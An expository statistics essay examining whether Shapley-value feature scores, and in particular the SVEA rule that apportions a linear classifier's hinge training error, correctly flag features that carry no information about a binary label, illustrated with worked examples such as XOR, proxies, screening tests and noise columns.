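# Do Shapley Values Reliably Identify Features That Carry No Signal for a Classifier?

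## Optimal classifiers, Shapley values, and what it means for a feature to carry no signal

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part in it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as part of cooperative game theory, the study of groups whose members can act together. Machine learning researchers later applied the rule to predictive models. They treat a model's inputs, called features, as the players and divide the model's accuracy, or one of its predictions, among them. For a bank that predicts loan defaults from income, age and postcode, the rule assigns one number to each of these inputs.

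Many practitioners use Shapley values to decide which features to keep. The usual procedure, as described in *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026), is to rank the features by a Shapley-type score and drop those that fall below a chosen threshold. This makes sense only if features that carry no information about the outcome get low scores, and if features with low scores carry no information. Neither condition follows from how the Shapley value works, and whether either holds depends a good deal on what "no information" means.

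### Binary classification and its best possible rule

In binary classification every case has a list of features $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$ and a label $Y$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$: default or no default, ill or healthy. A classifier is a function that guesses the label from the features. If someone knew the exact probability distribution behind the data, everything the features reveal about the label would be in one function,

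$$\eta(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x),$$

the true probability of the positive label given all features. The best guess follows directly. At a point $x$, the guess $+1$ is wrong with probability $1-\eta(x)$ and the guess $-1$ is wrong with probability $\eta(x)$, so one should guess $+1$ when $\eta(x)$ is above one half and $-1$ when it is below. This rule is the Bayes classifier. Its error at $x$ is $\min(\eta(x), 1-\eta(x))$, and no other classifier has a lower error rate. Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, prove that it is also unique, up to a set of points with probability zero, as long as every region of the feature space has some probability and exact ties at $\eta = 1/2$ have none.

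In practice nobody knows $\eta$. A learning algorithm searches some family of functions for a score $f(x)$ whose average loss on a sample is as small as possible, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. Three losses matter here:

- The 0-1 loss is 1 when the sign of $f(x)$ differs from $y$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate.
- The hinge loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$. Support vector machines minimise it.
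- The log loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$. Logistic regression minimises it.

The hinge and log losses both stand in for the error rate, which is hard to minimise directly, but they have different minimisers. *Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods* (2012) gives the score that minimises each loss when the distribution is known. For log loss it is $\log\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}$, from which one can compute $\eta$. For hinge loss it is the sign of $\eta(x) - 1/2$, which is the Bayes classifier itself, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) notes that $\eta$ cannot be recovered from it. Under the definition used in *Supervised Learning* (2020), a loss is strictly proper when the true probability is its unique minimiser, which holds for log loss but not for hinge loss.

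For a score $s$ between $-1$ and $1$, the expected hinge loss at a point is $1 + (1-2\eta)s$. This is linear in $s$, so it reaches its minimum at $s = -1$ or $s = 1$. The minimum is $2\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$, twice the error of the Bayes classifier at that point. If the distribution is known and $f$ is unrestricted, the minimum hinge loss therefore contains the same information as the lowest error rate. For example, the optimal score is 1 both where $\eta$ is 0.6 and where it is 0.9.

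### The Shapley value in two forms

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$, which assigns a worth $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players, called a coalition, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$. When the players are features, $v(S)$ might be the amount by which the average loss falls when a classifier can use the features in $S$ rather than none. The marginal contribution of feature $j$ to $S$ is $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$. It usually depends on $S$. For example, a second thermometer's reading adds little if $S$ already includes the first thermometer's reading, but it can add a lot otherwise.

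Shapley's answer to this dependence was to average. Let the features enter one at a time, note what $j$ adds on its arrival, and take the mean over all $n!$ orders of entry:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B_j^{\pi} \cup \{j\}\big) - v\big(B_j^{\pi}\big)\Big],$$

where $B_j^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $j$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same set in front of $j$. For a given $S$ there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange its members and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those that come after $j$, and collecting equal terms gives the form that most papers print:

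$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

With two features, the Shapley value of feature 1 is $\phi_1 = \tfrac12 v(\{1\}) + \tfrac12\,[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})]$, the average of its value alone and what it adds to feature 2. In general, each coalition size from 0 to $n-1$ has a total weight of $1/n$. Only one coalition contains all the other features, so what feature $j$ adds to them gets a weight of $1/n$. With twenty features, that is 5% of the weight, and the other 95% goes to coalitions that are missing some of the other features, a situation that never arises for a classifier that has them all.

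Four axioms single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the values of all players sum to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition have the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition has value zero.
- Linearity: the value in a sum of two games is the sum of the values in each.

Shapley's own list of axioms was shorter because he included the null-player condition in efficiency (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). In *Interpretable feature subset selection*, Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi (2020) use a later list by H. P. Young, which replaces the last two axioms with the single condition that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games has the same value in both. All of these lists describe how to pay players fairly. According to *Feature Importance* (2023), it is unclear why a feature's importance in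 a statistical model should depend on every possible submodel, or why importances should add up to a total when features interact.

### Dividing a loss and dividing a prediction

The formula fits any value function, and the literature on features uses quite different ones under the same name.

Some scores divide a loss over a whole dataset or distribution. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, separate two versions. In one, $v(S)$ is the fall in expected loss that the best possible model achieves with the features in $S$. This is a population game: it depends on the true distribution and on no particular sample or model. With log loss, $v(S)$ is then the mutual information between the label and $X_S$, the average amount by which knowing $X_S$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and the Shapley value is a weighted average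 of conditional mutual informations:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\; I(Y; X_j \mid X_S).$$

In the other version, a trained model $f$ stays fixed. When features are missing, its output is replaced by its average given the remaining features, $f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, and $v(S)$ is the resulting fall in expected loss. Covert and colleagues call the Shapley values of this game SAGE values. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that computing them doesn't require training new models for the coalitions. Tripathi and colleagues instead fit a new linear classifier to the training data for every coalition.

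SHAP values divide a single prediction of a fixed model among the features. For a case $x$, the value function is $v_x(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - E[f(X)]$, and the SHAP values $\phi_j(x)$ sum to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$, the difference between this prediction and the average one. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls this property local accuracy. If a model puts an applicant's probability of default at 0.30 and the average applicant's at 0.12, the SHAP values sum to 0.18, though some can be negative. To rank features, practitioners usually average the absolute SHAP values over many cases, which gives each feature's aggregate SHAP value.

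The label $Y$ is not part of the definition of a SHAP value and affects it only through the training of $f$. If training makes a flexible model's predictions vary with a column of random numbers, that column has a positive aggregate SHAP value, even if including it makes predictions on new cases worse. A score that divides the loss on new cases can reflect this harm. The two kinds of score are related, since Covert and colleagues show that a SAGE value is the average, over cases, of the Shapley values obtained by dividing each case's loss instead of its prediction.

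The definitions above average over missing features using their distribution given the observed features. Many implementations instead draw the missing features from their overall distribution, ignoring correlations. Covert and colleagues remark that this makes the scores reflect the information in each feature less and the model's mechanism more. If $f$ ignores a feature, the second method gives it a SHAP value of zero. The first method can give it a nonzero value, because observing it changes what one expects of the features that $f$ does use.

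### What a zero score implies

The null-player axiom says that a player who adds nothing to any coalition has a Shapley value of zero. It does not guarantee the converse, as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) stress in *Null importance*, a paper that sorts importance methods by what a zero score means in each. A player with value zero may add something to many coalitions, provided that the gains and losses cancel, so a zero value does not guarantee that a feature is useless.

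Two independent fair coins $X_1, X_2 \in \{0,1\}$ are enough to show it. Let a model output these probabilities:

| | $X_2 = 0$ | $X_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 0$ | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| $X_1 = 1$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |

At $x = (1,1)$, the SHAP value of $X_1$ is zero, although changing $X_1$ changes the output whatever $X_2$ is. The average prediction is 0.55, and learning that $X_1 = 1$ lowers it to 0.50, a contribution of $-0.05$. If $X_2 = 1$ is already known, the average is again 0.55, and learning that $X_1 = 1$ raises it to 0.60, a contribution of $+0.05$. The SHAP value is the mean of these two contributions. Averaging over cases helps here because the SHAP value of $X_1$ is 0.1 in size when $X_2 = 0$, so its aggregate SHAP value is 0.05. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers in which a feature that is essential to a prediction has a SHAP value of zero for that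 prediction.

Contributions can cancel only if some are positive and others negative, so they cannot cancel when adding a feature never reduces $v$. This condition holds in a population game where each coalition gets its best possible classifier, because that classifier can always ignore a new feature. The Shapley value is then a sum of non-negative contributions with positive weights, which is zero only if every contribution is zero. In such a game, a feature whose Shapley value is exactly zero therefore adds nothing to any coalition. In particular, it adds nothing to the coalition of all other features, which is the implication that Zheng and Raskutti use.

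The axiom's other weakness is that it refers to $v$ and not to $\eta$. A feature "adds nothing" if including it does not lower the minimum of the chosen loss over the chosen family of classifiers. To relate this to whether $\eta$ depends on the feature, we need to specify which kinds of dependence would lower that minimum.

### Four meanings of "no signal"

**$\eta$ does not depend on the feature.** One can write $\eta$ as a function of the other features alone, so the feature adds no information about the label once the others are known. We call such a feature zero-weight. Equivalently, for a binary label, $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ given all other features, which Raskutti and colleagues call the conditional statistical null. For labels with many values, this independence is a stronger condition than the average label not depending on the feature, since a feature might affect only the spread.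 The two conditions are equivalent for a binary label because $\eta$ determines its whole distribution. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, prove this equivalence for classification and propose a "minimal axiom" for importance scores: the score should be zero if and only if the feature is zero-weight.

Exact duplicates are a problem for this definition. If $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, each is redundant given the other, so both have zero weight even when dropping both would greatly reduce accuracy. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and the positivity condition of Nilsson and colleagues also excludes it.

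**The Bayes classifier does not depend on the feature.** Every zero-weight feature satisfies this condition, because the Bayes classifier is a function of $\eta$. The converse fails. Let $X_1$ be a fair coin, and let $\eta$ be 0.6 for tails and 0.9 for heads. Both values are above one half, so the Bayes classifier always predicts $+1$, and its error rate is 0.25 with or without the coin. Nilsson and colleagues give a continuous example with one feature between 0 and 1 and $\eta(x) = x/2$, where the Bayes classifier predicts $-1$ almost everywhere.

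Whether such a feature carries signal depends on what the classifier is for. A doctor who only has to choose between two treatments can ignore it if both errors are equally bad, but an insurer setting a premium cannot. The loss determines which of these views a Shapley value reflects. In the coin example, the hinge loss is 0.5 with or without the feature, so $\phi_1 = 0$. Adding the feature lowers the log loss from 0.562 to 0.499 (in natural logarithms), so $\phi_1 = 0.063$. For the same distribution, the feature is therefore a null player under the hinge loss but has positive value under the log loss.

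**The feature is independent of the label.** By itself, the feature does not help predict $Y$. Raskutti and colleagues call this the marginal statistical null. Screening methods that test one feature at a time look for this property, but it is a poor guide to whether $\eta$ depends on the feature. In the standard counterexample, XOR (exclusive or), $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coins and the label is $+1$ exactly when they differ. Either feature alone leaves the label at even odds, but the two together determine it. Each is a suppressor, meaning a feature that is independent of the label by itself but on which $\eta$ depends because it helps to interpret another feature.

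In the XOR example, both coins get a positive Shapley value if the classifier can represent XOR. Neither coin alone reduces the error rate, but the two together reduce it from 0.5 to 0, so each has a value of $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 = 0.25$. With linear classifiers and hinge loss, both values are zero. A linear score has the same sum over the two cases with label $+1$ as over the two with label $-1$, so its average hinge loss over the four cases cannot be below 1, which is also the loss with no features. Neither coin therefore adds anything to any coalition, even though $\eta$ depends only on the two coins.

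Conversely, a feature can have zero weight without being independent of the label. A proxy is a zero-weight feature that still predicts the label when some other feature is missing, such as a noisy copy of the one feature that matters. A zero-weight feature that is independent of the other features cannot be a proxy, and Raskutti and colleagues prove that it is independent of the label too. In fact, it is a pure noise feature, independent of the label and the other features taken together.

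**The feature adds nothing to any coalition.** This is the null player again, the only one of the four properties that appears in the Shapley axioms. In the population game with log loss and no restriction on the classifiers, it means that $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ given $X_S$ for every $S$, from the empty set up to the set of all other features. A null player is then both zero-weight and independent of the label, which makes this the strictest of the four properties here. Pure noise features have it, but so do some others. For example, two columns of random numbers that are correlated with each other, but unrelated to the label and the remaining features, add nothing to any coalition. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the condition when they write that only a feature independent of the target and of all other features has a score of zero.

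The table shows how the four meanings apply to the cases above, assuming the distribution is known and any classifier is allowed. In the proxy case, $X_1$ is a fair coin that sets $\eta$ to 0.1 or 0.9, and $X_2$ is a second coin that matches $X_1$ 80% of the time.

| Feature | Zero weight in $\eta$ | Bayes classifier ignores it | Independent of the label | Null player, hinge loss | Null player, log loss |
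|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves $\eta$ between 0.6 and 0.9 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Either coin in XOR | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Noisy copy $X_2$ (proxy) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Pure noise | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All the columns agree only for pure noise. Restricting the family of classifiers adds more mismatches, in both directions. In XOR, a linear family made two indispensable features worthless. Raskutti and colleagues give a case in which it makes a redundant feature valuable. Their example has a numerical outcome instead of a label. $X_1$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and both $X_2$ and the outcome equal $X_1^2$. $X_2$ adds no information once $X_1$ is known, but a linear predictor cannot square $X_1$, so it does much worse without $X_2$.

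All four meanings concern prediction, which is different from causal relevance. If a treatment affects the outcome only through blood pressure, and blood pressure is among the features, the treatment has zero weight in $\eta$ even though it affects the patient.

### The question in precise form

Features with zero weight in $\eta$ are the natural ones to discard. A perfect classifier could do without them, even if it had to report probabilities, and keeping them can increase error when data are limited. Nilsson and colleagues trained linear support vector machines on between 10 and 100 examples with ten features. Five of the features determined $\eta$, and the other five were noisy variables related to those five. Averaged over 20 runs, the error rate was higher with all ten features than with only the five that determined $\eta$.

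For any Shapley-type score, we can ask whether zero weight in $\eta$ implies a zero or recognisably low score, and whether such a score implies zero weight. A person must be able to check that a score is "recognisably" low without knowing $\eta$. For example, the feature could rank below every feature with weight, or its score could fall on one side of a cut-off fixed in advance. Tripathi and colleagues propose a cut-off at zero for a rescaled Shapley value, and report that it identifies the features that the Bayes classifier ignores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that using a global Shapley score to select features is a separate modelling decision, and that the game has to match the statistical aim of the selection.

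It follows from the definitions that, in a population game with log loss and unrestricted classifiers, a score of exactly zero implies zero weight. With hinge loss, it implies only that the Bayes classifier does not need the feature, as the coin with 0.6 and 0.9 shows. In the other direction, zero weight guarantees a score of zero for pure noise but not for proxies. In the log-loss game, proxies always have a positive score because they add information to at least one coalition and remove it from none. The axioms do not determine how large that score can be compared with the scores of features on which $\eta$ does depend.

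## The classification game: sharing training error among features

Most Shapley scores rank features and leave the user to choose a cut-off. Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi (2020) propose a rule with nothing to tune. They divide a linear classifier's training error among the features and keep those whose share is negative. Their paper, *On Feature Interactions Identified by Shapley Values of Binary Classification Games*, is a longer account of the method mentioned above.

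The idea of treating features as players is older. Cohen, Dror and Ruppin (2005), in *Feature Selection Based on the Shapley Value*, trained a classifier on each coalition and took $v(S)$ to be its accuracy on validation data, which are cases held back from training. Their algorithm estimates Shapley values from random orderings, adds the best features or removes the worst, and re-estimates the values of the remaining candidates. It stops when no candidate passes a user-set threshold. A journal version followed in 2007. Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection*, still refit a model for every coalition they examine and evaluate it on validation data. They avoid a cut-off on the score, but they must choose a quota, which is the fraction of the full model's performance that a coalition must reach to count as acceptable.

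An extra feature can increase a classifier's error on validation data, so Shapley values based on that error can be negative, and zero is a natural cut-off. Tripathi and colleagues use training error, which an extra feature can never increase. No Shapley value in their game is negative, so they need a different cut-off.

### A linear program for every coalition

Suppose there are $m$ training cases, where $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in case $i$ and $y_i$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$. For a coalition $S$, Tripathi and colleagues look for the linear classifier with the lowest average hinge loss that uses only the features in $S$:

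$$L(S) = \min_{w,\,b,\,\xi}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\Big(\sum_{j\in S} w_j x_{ij} + b\Big) \ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The variable $\xi_i$ is the amount by which case $i$ falls short of a score of 1 on the correct side. At the optimum it equals the hinge loss of that case. The objective and the constraints are linear in the weights $w_j$, the intercept $b$ and the $\xi_i$, so this is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Each coalition has its own program. Twenty features give about a million coalitions. For datasets with ten or more features, Tripathi and colleagues sample orderings of the features instead of solving every program.

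The empty coalition has only an intercept. If a share $p$ of the labels is positive, its minimum loss is $c = 2\min(p, 1-p)$, which equals 1 when the labels are balanced.

The value of a coalition is the error it removes:

$$v(S) = c - L(S).$$

For example, suppose a single feature takes values $\pm1$ and matches a balanced label with probability $q > \tfrac12$. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the expected loss is $q(1-w) + (1-q)(1+w)$, which falls as $w$ increases and reaches $2(1-q)$ at $w = 1$. Raising $w$ above 1 only increases the loss on mismatches. A feature that matches the label 90% of the time therefore has a hinge error of 0.2 and a value of 0.8.

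The game is monotonic, meaning that a coalition's value never falls when it gains features. If $S$ is part of a larger coalition $T$, the program for $T$ can reproduce the best classifier for $S$ by setting the extra weights to zero, so $L(T) \le L(S)$ and $v(T) \ge v(S)$. This holds even when the added feature is a column of random numbers, since the program can give the column zero weight or use it to fit chance patterns in the sample.

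Monotonicity alone would not make the game informative. If we replaced the linear classifiers with a family flexible enough to fit any labelling of distinct points, and every feature were continuous, so that no two cases shared a value, any single feature would bring the training error to zero. Every non-empty coalition would then have value $c$, and every feature would have Shapley value $c/n$, whether it was informative or random. The restriction to linear classifiers prevents this, but it also means the game misses any signal that a linear score cannot express.

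### From Shapley values to shares of the error

By the efficiency axiom, the Shapley values of all $n$ features sum to $v(N) = c - L(N)$. Rearranging gives

$$L(N) = c - \sum_{j=1}^n \phi_j = \sum_{j=1}^n \Big(\frac cn - \phi_j\Big).$$

Tripathi and colleagues call the term in brackets the Shapley value based error apportioning, or SVEA, of feature $j$:

$$e_j = \frac cn - \phi_j.$$

Each feature starts with an equal share of $c$, the error with no features, and gets credit for the error it removes. Any other division of $c$ would give the same total. The equal division treats the features symmetrically, but it also makes the sign of $e_j$ depend on the number of columns in the table.

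SVEA and the Shapley value differ only by a constant and a sign, so ranking features by one reverses the ranking by the other. The only thing SVEA adds is a zero point on the scale.

A second form of the score comes from separating out the contribution that a feature makes when it enters first. That contribution is $c - L(\{j\})$, with weight $1/n$, so $c$ cancels:

$$e_j = \frac{L(\{j\})}{n} - \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}\\ S \ne \varnothing}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[L(S) - L(S\cup\{j\})\big].$$

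The first term is $1/n$ of the feature's error when used alone. We subtract from it a weighted sum of the reductions in error from adding the feature to each non-empty coalition. None of these reductions is negative, so $e_j$ is at most $L(\{j\})/n$. Tripathi and colleagues use this to prove that no feature's share of the error exceeds its error when used alone, which is called individual rationality.

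### The dominant player

Tripathi and colleagues explain a negative share of the error as the result of bargaining. If one feature is good enough to classify alone, the other features have to pay it to join their coalition. Because the quantity being divided is a cost, the payment appears as a negative share. Tripathi and colleagues therefore describe the features with negative SVEA as the dominant ones.

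They prove a version of this for two features. Let the features have errors $g$ and $G$ when used alone, and $g'$ together. The formula above gives

$$e_1 = \frac{g + g' - G}{2}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{G + g' - g}{2}.$$

The value $e_1$ is negative exactly when $G > g + g'$, meaning that the second feature's error alone exceeds the sum of the first feature's error and the joint error. Because $g'$ is at most $g$, this holds whenever $G$ is more than twice $g$. In that case, $e_2$ is not negative.

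The result is correct, but it covers only two features of very unequal strength, and the paper extends it to more features by analogy. The analogy fails in one of the paper's own examples, which shows that a feature can dominate the others without removing enough error for its share to fall below zero. In the Titanic dataset, which has three features and 2,201 cases, the third feature alone removes 0.1977 of the hinge error, exactly as much as all three together. Its Shapley value is about 0.196, nearly the whole of the total. Its SVEA is still positive, as are those of the other two, because even this feature leaves most of the error in place, which keeps the first term in the second form of the score large.

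### Three readings of the sign

Tripathi and colleagues draw several conclusions from the sign of SVEA, and the most relevant here concerns the Bayes classifier. They consider two classes with normally distributed features, where some features have the same mean in both classes and the rest have opposite means. They show that $\eta$ then depends only on the features with opposite means. They observe that the scheme identifies the features missing from the Bayes classifier as those with $e_j > 0$.

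This claim is an observation supported by simulated data, not a theorem. The proof gives the formula for $\eta$ and does not involve SVEA. In the simulations, the two kinds of feature are easy to separate because the features missing from $\eta$ are unrelated to the label and to the other features. Such a feature has a Shapley value of zero in the population game, so its SVEA is $c/n$, which is positive. The claim therefore holds for pure noise whenever the distribution is known. It is in doubt for proxies and for features that the Bayes classifier uses.

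For some real datasets, no feature has a negative SVEA. If the claim about the Bayes classifier held generally, none of the features in these datasets would matter for the best prediction. But in a note to their benchmark comparison, Tripathi and colleagues take such a result to mean that no feature dominates "and hence all features are important". They therefore interpret a positive SVEA as a sign of irrelevance when some other feature has a negative one, and as a sign of importance when no feature does.

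Tripathi and colleagues also say that the features with negative SVEA span the part of the feature space where most of the data lie. But SVEA cannot measure how widely a feature varies. If we multiply a column by 1,000, the linear program can divide its weight by 1,000 and get the same scores for every case, so $L(S)$ does not change for any coalition, and neither does any SVEA. The theorem they offer in support assumes that the low-variance features have mean zero in both classes, then bounds the probability that their values are close to zero. It does not involve Shapley values. Such features get a positive SVEA because a linear classifier gains little from them, not because their variance is low.

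### Three useful features, all with positive scores

The SVEAs sum to $L(N)$, the training error of the classifier with all features. This error is an average hinge loss, which cannot be negative, so at least one feature must have an SVEA that is either zero or positive. A positive SVEA marks a feature as unimportant, and this can happen even if the Bayes classifier depends on every feature. If the features are interchangeable, each has an SVEA of $L(N)/n$ by the symmetry axiom, so none is negative.

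In this example, three tests screen patients for a disease that half of them have. Each test is right with probability 0.7, and the errors are independent given the patient's true condition. We code the results and the label as $\pm1$ and assume the sample is large enough that averages equal expected values.

One test has a hinge error of $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. With two tests, each weighted one half, the score is zero when they disagree, which happens 42% of the time and gives an error of 1. Both are wrong 9% of the time, which gives an error of 2. The total is $0.42 + 0.18 = 0.6$, so the second test does not reduce the error. With three tests, the best linear score is their sum. The error is zero when at least two tests are right, 2 when exactly one is right (probability 0.189), and 4 when none is right (probability 0.027). The total is $0.378 + 0.108 = 0.486$.

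| Tests available | Hinge error | Error removed, $v$ | Added by the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.000 | |
| One | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Two | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| Three | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.114 |

A test is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its Shapley value is $(0.400 + 0 + 0.114)/3 = 0.171$. The equal share of the no-feature error is $1/3$, so each test's SVEA is $0.333 - 0.171 = 0.162$.

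The Bayes classifier is a majority vote of the three tests, but all three have positive SVEA, which would indicate that the classifier uses none of them. Dropping one or two of the tests raises the error rate from 0.216 to 0.3. Dropping every feature with positive SVEA would leave only guessing, with an error rate of 0.5.

The other reading, that all features are important when none has a negative score, gives the right answer for these tests. But three columns of pure noise would also count as important under this reading, because they too would get equal positive scores, 0.333 each.

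We can say more about how many features the rule can select. If $k$ features have negative SVEA, each has a Shapley value above $c/n$. No Shapley value is negative in this game, so the $k$ values together cannot exceed $v(N)$. It follows that

$$\frac kn < \frac{v(N)}{c}.$$

The fraction of features with a negative score is always smaller than the fraction of the no-feature error that the full classifier removes. The three tests together remove 51.4% of that error, so at most one of them could have had a negative score, however unequal the tests were. When the label is hard to predict, the rule can therefore select only a small fraction of the features, even if $\eta$ depends on all of them.

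At the other extreme, a linear classifier separates the dataset perfectly, so $L(N)$ and the sum of the SVEAs are both zero. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that some feature must then have a negative score, although all the scores can also be exactly zero, as they are for two identical features that both separate the data. They decline to interpret the negative features in one such dataset as the important ones.

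This matters for tables with more columns than rows. A linear classifier with $n$ features and an intercept can fit any labels for up to $n+1$ cases, barring coincidences such as three points on a line. Even if all $n$ columns are random numbers, the training error is zero and the SVEAs sum to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one random column then has a negative SVEA, although pure noise has a positive one when the distribution is known.

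### A proxy and three columns of noise

Shapley values can err by giving a useful feature a positive score or a zero-weight feature a negative one. A small change to the number of columns is enough to produce the second error.

The proxy from the previous section shows this. $X_1$ matches a balanced label with probability 0.9, and $X_2$, which has zero weight in $\eta$, matches $X_1$ with probability 0.8 whatever the label is. By itself, $X_2$ matches the label with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$.

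Used alone, $X_1$ has a hinge error of 0.2 and $X_2$ has one of 0.52. Together they have 0.2. The corresponding values are 0.8, 0.48 and 0.8, and the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.8) + \tfrac12(0.8 - 0.48) = 0.56, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.48) + \tfrac12(0.8 - 0.8) = 0.24.$$

All of $X_2$'s 0.24 comes from the order where it enters before $X_1$. Raskutti and colleagues describe the same effect in a chain of three features, each a noisy version of the one before, where the outcome depends directly only on the last. The first feature adds nothing once the last is available, but it improves coalitions that lack the last, so its Shapley value is not zero. They conclude that loss-based Shapley values should not be used as a general test of whether a feature adds anything to the full set.

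With two features, the cut-off is $c/n = 0.5$. The SVEAs are $-0.06$ for $X_1$ and $0.26$ for $X_2$, so the rule correctly keeps $X_1$ and drops the proxy, $X_2$. This agrees with the two-feature result above, since 0.52 is more than twice 0.2.

If we add three columns of pure noise and the distribution is known, the new columns are null players, so their Shapley values are zero. The values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ do not change, because both features add what they added before, wherever the noise columns appear in an ordering. But there are now five features, so $c/n$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

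| Feature | Shapley value | SVEA, two features | SVEA, five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.56 | −0.06 | −0.36 |
| $X_2$ (proxy) | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Each noise column | 0.00 | | 0.20 |

$X_2$ now counts as important only because the number of columns has changed. Its Shapley value and its relation to the label and to $X_1$ are the same as before.

Adding three noise columns also reverses the result for the screening tests. With six features the cut-off is $1/6 = 0.167$, just below the tests' Shapley value of 0.171. All three SVEAs change from 0.162 to about $-0.005$, and the rule keeps exactly the features that the Bayes classifier uses. The added noise improves the selection here but worsens it in the other case, and someone who does not know $\eta$ cannot tell which case applies.

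In the population game, any feature with a positive Shapley value gets a negative SVEA once $n$ exceeds $c/\phi_j$. For example, a weak proxy with a value of 0.01 passes when the label is balanced and there are more than 100 features. In a finite sample, noise features also pick up small positive values, so the calculation is less exact, but the cut-off still shrinks as features are added.

The rule can also give a different answer when it is applied again to the features it kept. From the five columns above, it keeps $X_1$ and $X_2$, but when applied again to those two, it drops $X_2$. For the screening tests with noise, the first pass keeps the three tests, and in the second pass no score is negative. Cohen and colleagues also recompute the scores after each round of selection, but their threshold does not depend on how many features remain.

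Both sign changes follow from the Shapley axioms. The null-player property keeps the noise's Shapley value at zero, and efficiency fixes the total that the other features share. *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) uses toy counterexamples to argue more generally that the axioms may work against the goals of feature selection. SVEA's difficulty comes from combining those axioms with a cut-off that depends on $n$.

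### What the cut-off compares

A feature has a negative SVEA when $\phi_j > c/n$, that is, when its Shapley value is more than an equal share of the error without any features. Since the average Shapley value is $(c - L(N))/n$, the condition can also be written as

$$\phi_j - \bar\phi > \frac{L(N)}{n},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average over all features. A feature has to beat the average, and by a larger margin when the classifier still makes many errors. This is a measure of how much a feature stands out among the columns that happen to be in the table.

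*Feature Importance* raises the question of what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean, and notes that users informally take larger values to mean more importance. SVEA provides a reference point for the size of the value. A feature that exceeds $c/n$ has more than its equal share of credit, which may be useful for making a short list of strong predictors. But this comparison does not show whether $\eta$ depends on the feature. The screening tests do not exceed $c/n$ even though they have weight in $\eta$, while the proxy, which has no weight, exceeds it once the table has enough columns.

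The linear restriction adds another source of error that changing $n$ cannot fix. In the XOR example from the previous section, both coins have a Shapley value of zero, so each has an SVEA of 0.5. The Bayes classifier depends on both coins, but they score the same as two columns of noise. Adding more noise columns lowers $c/n$ but never makes it negative, so the coins can never be selected.

In the proxy example, the ranking is better than the cut-off. $X_1$ comes first, $X_2$ second and the noise last, however many noise columns there are. But the scores do not show that the selection should stop after $X_1$. A perfect selection would exclude a proxy with a Shapley value of 0.24 but keep a screening test with a lower value, 0.171.

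### Regularisation and kernels

Practical support vector machines rarely minimise the hinge loss alone. They usually add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, to limit overfitting. Tripathi and colleagues try this with the objective

$$C\sum_{i=1}^m \xi_i + \frac12\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where a larger $C$ puts more emphasis on fitting the data. If they subtract the minimum of this objective from the original $c$, the result can be negative, which would mean that a coalition is worth less than no features at all.

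Part of the problem is that $c$ and the new objective are on different scales: $c$ is an average loss, while the new objective is a weighted total plus a penalty. If the same objective were used for the empty coalition, with all weights at zero, the value would not be negative. It would also remain monotonic for linear classifiers, since extra features with zero weight do not increase the penalty.

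Tripathi and colleagues instead fit the regularised classifier and define the value as $c$ minus its average hinge loss, leaving out the regularisation term. This value was positive in all their experiments, though they have no proof that it must be. It can also fall when a feature is added, because training now minimises a combination of the loss and the size of the weights, and a new feature may allow smaller weights but a slightly worse fit. On the three synthetic and two real datasets for which they computed Shapley values exactly, the same features had negative SVEA with and without regularisation.

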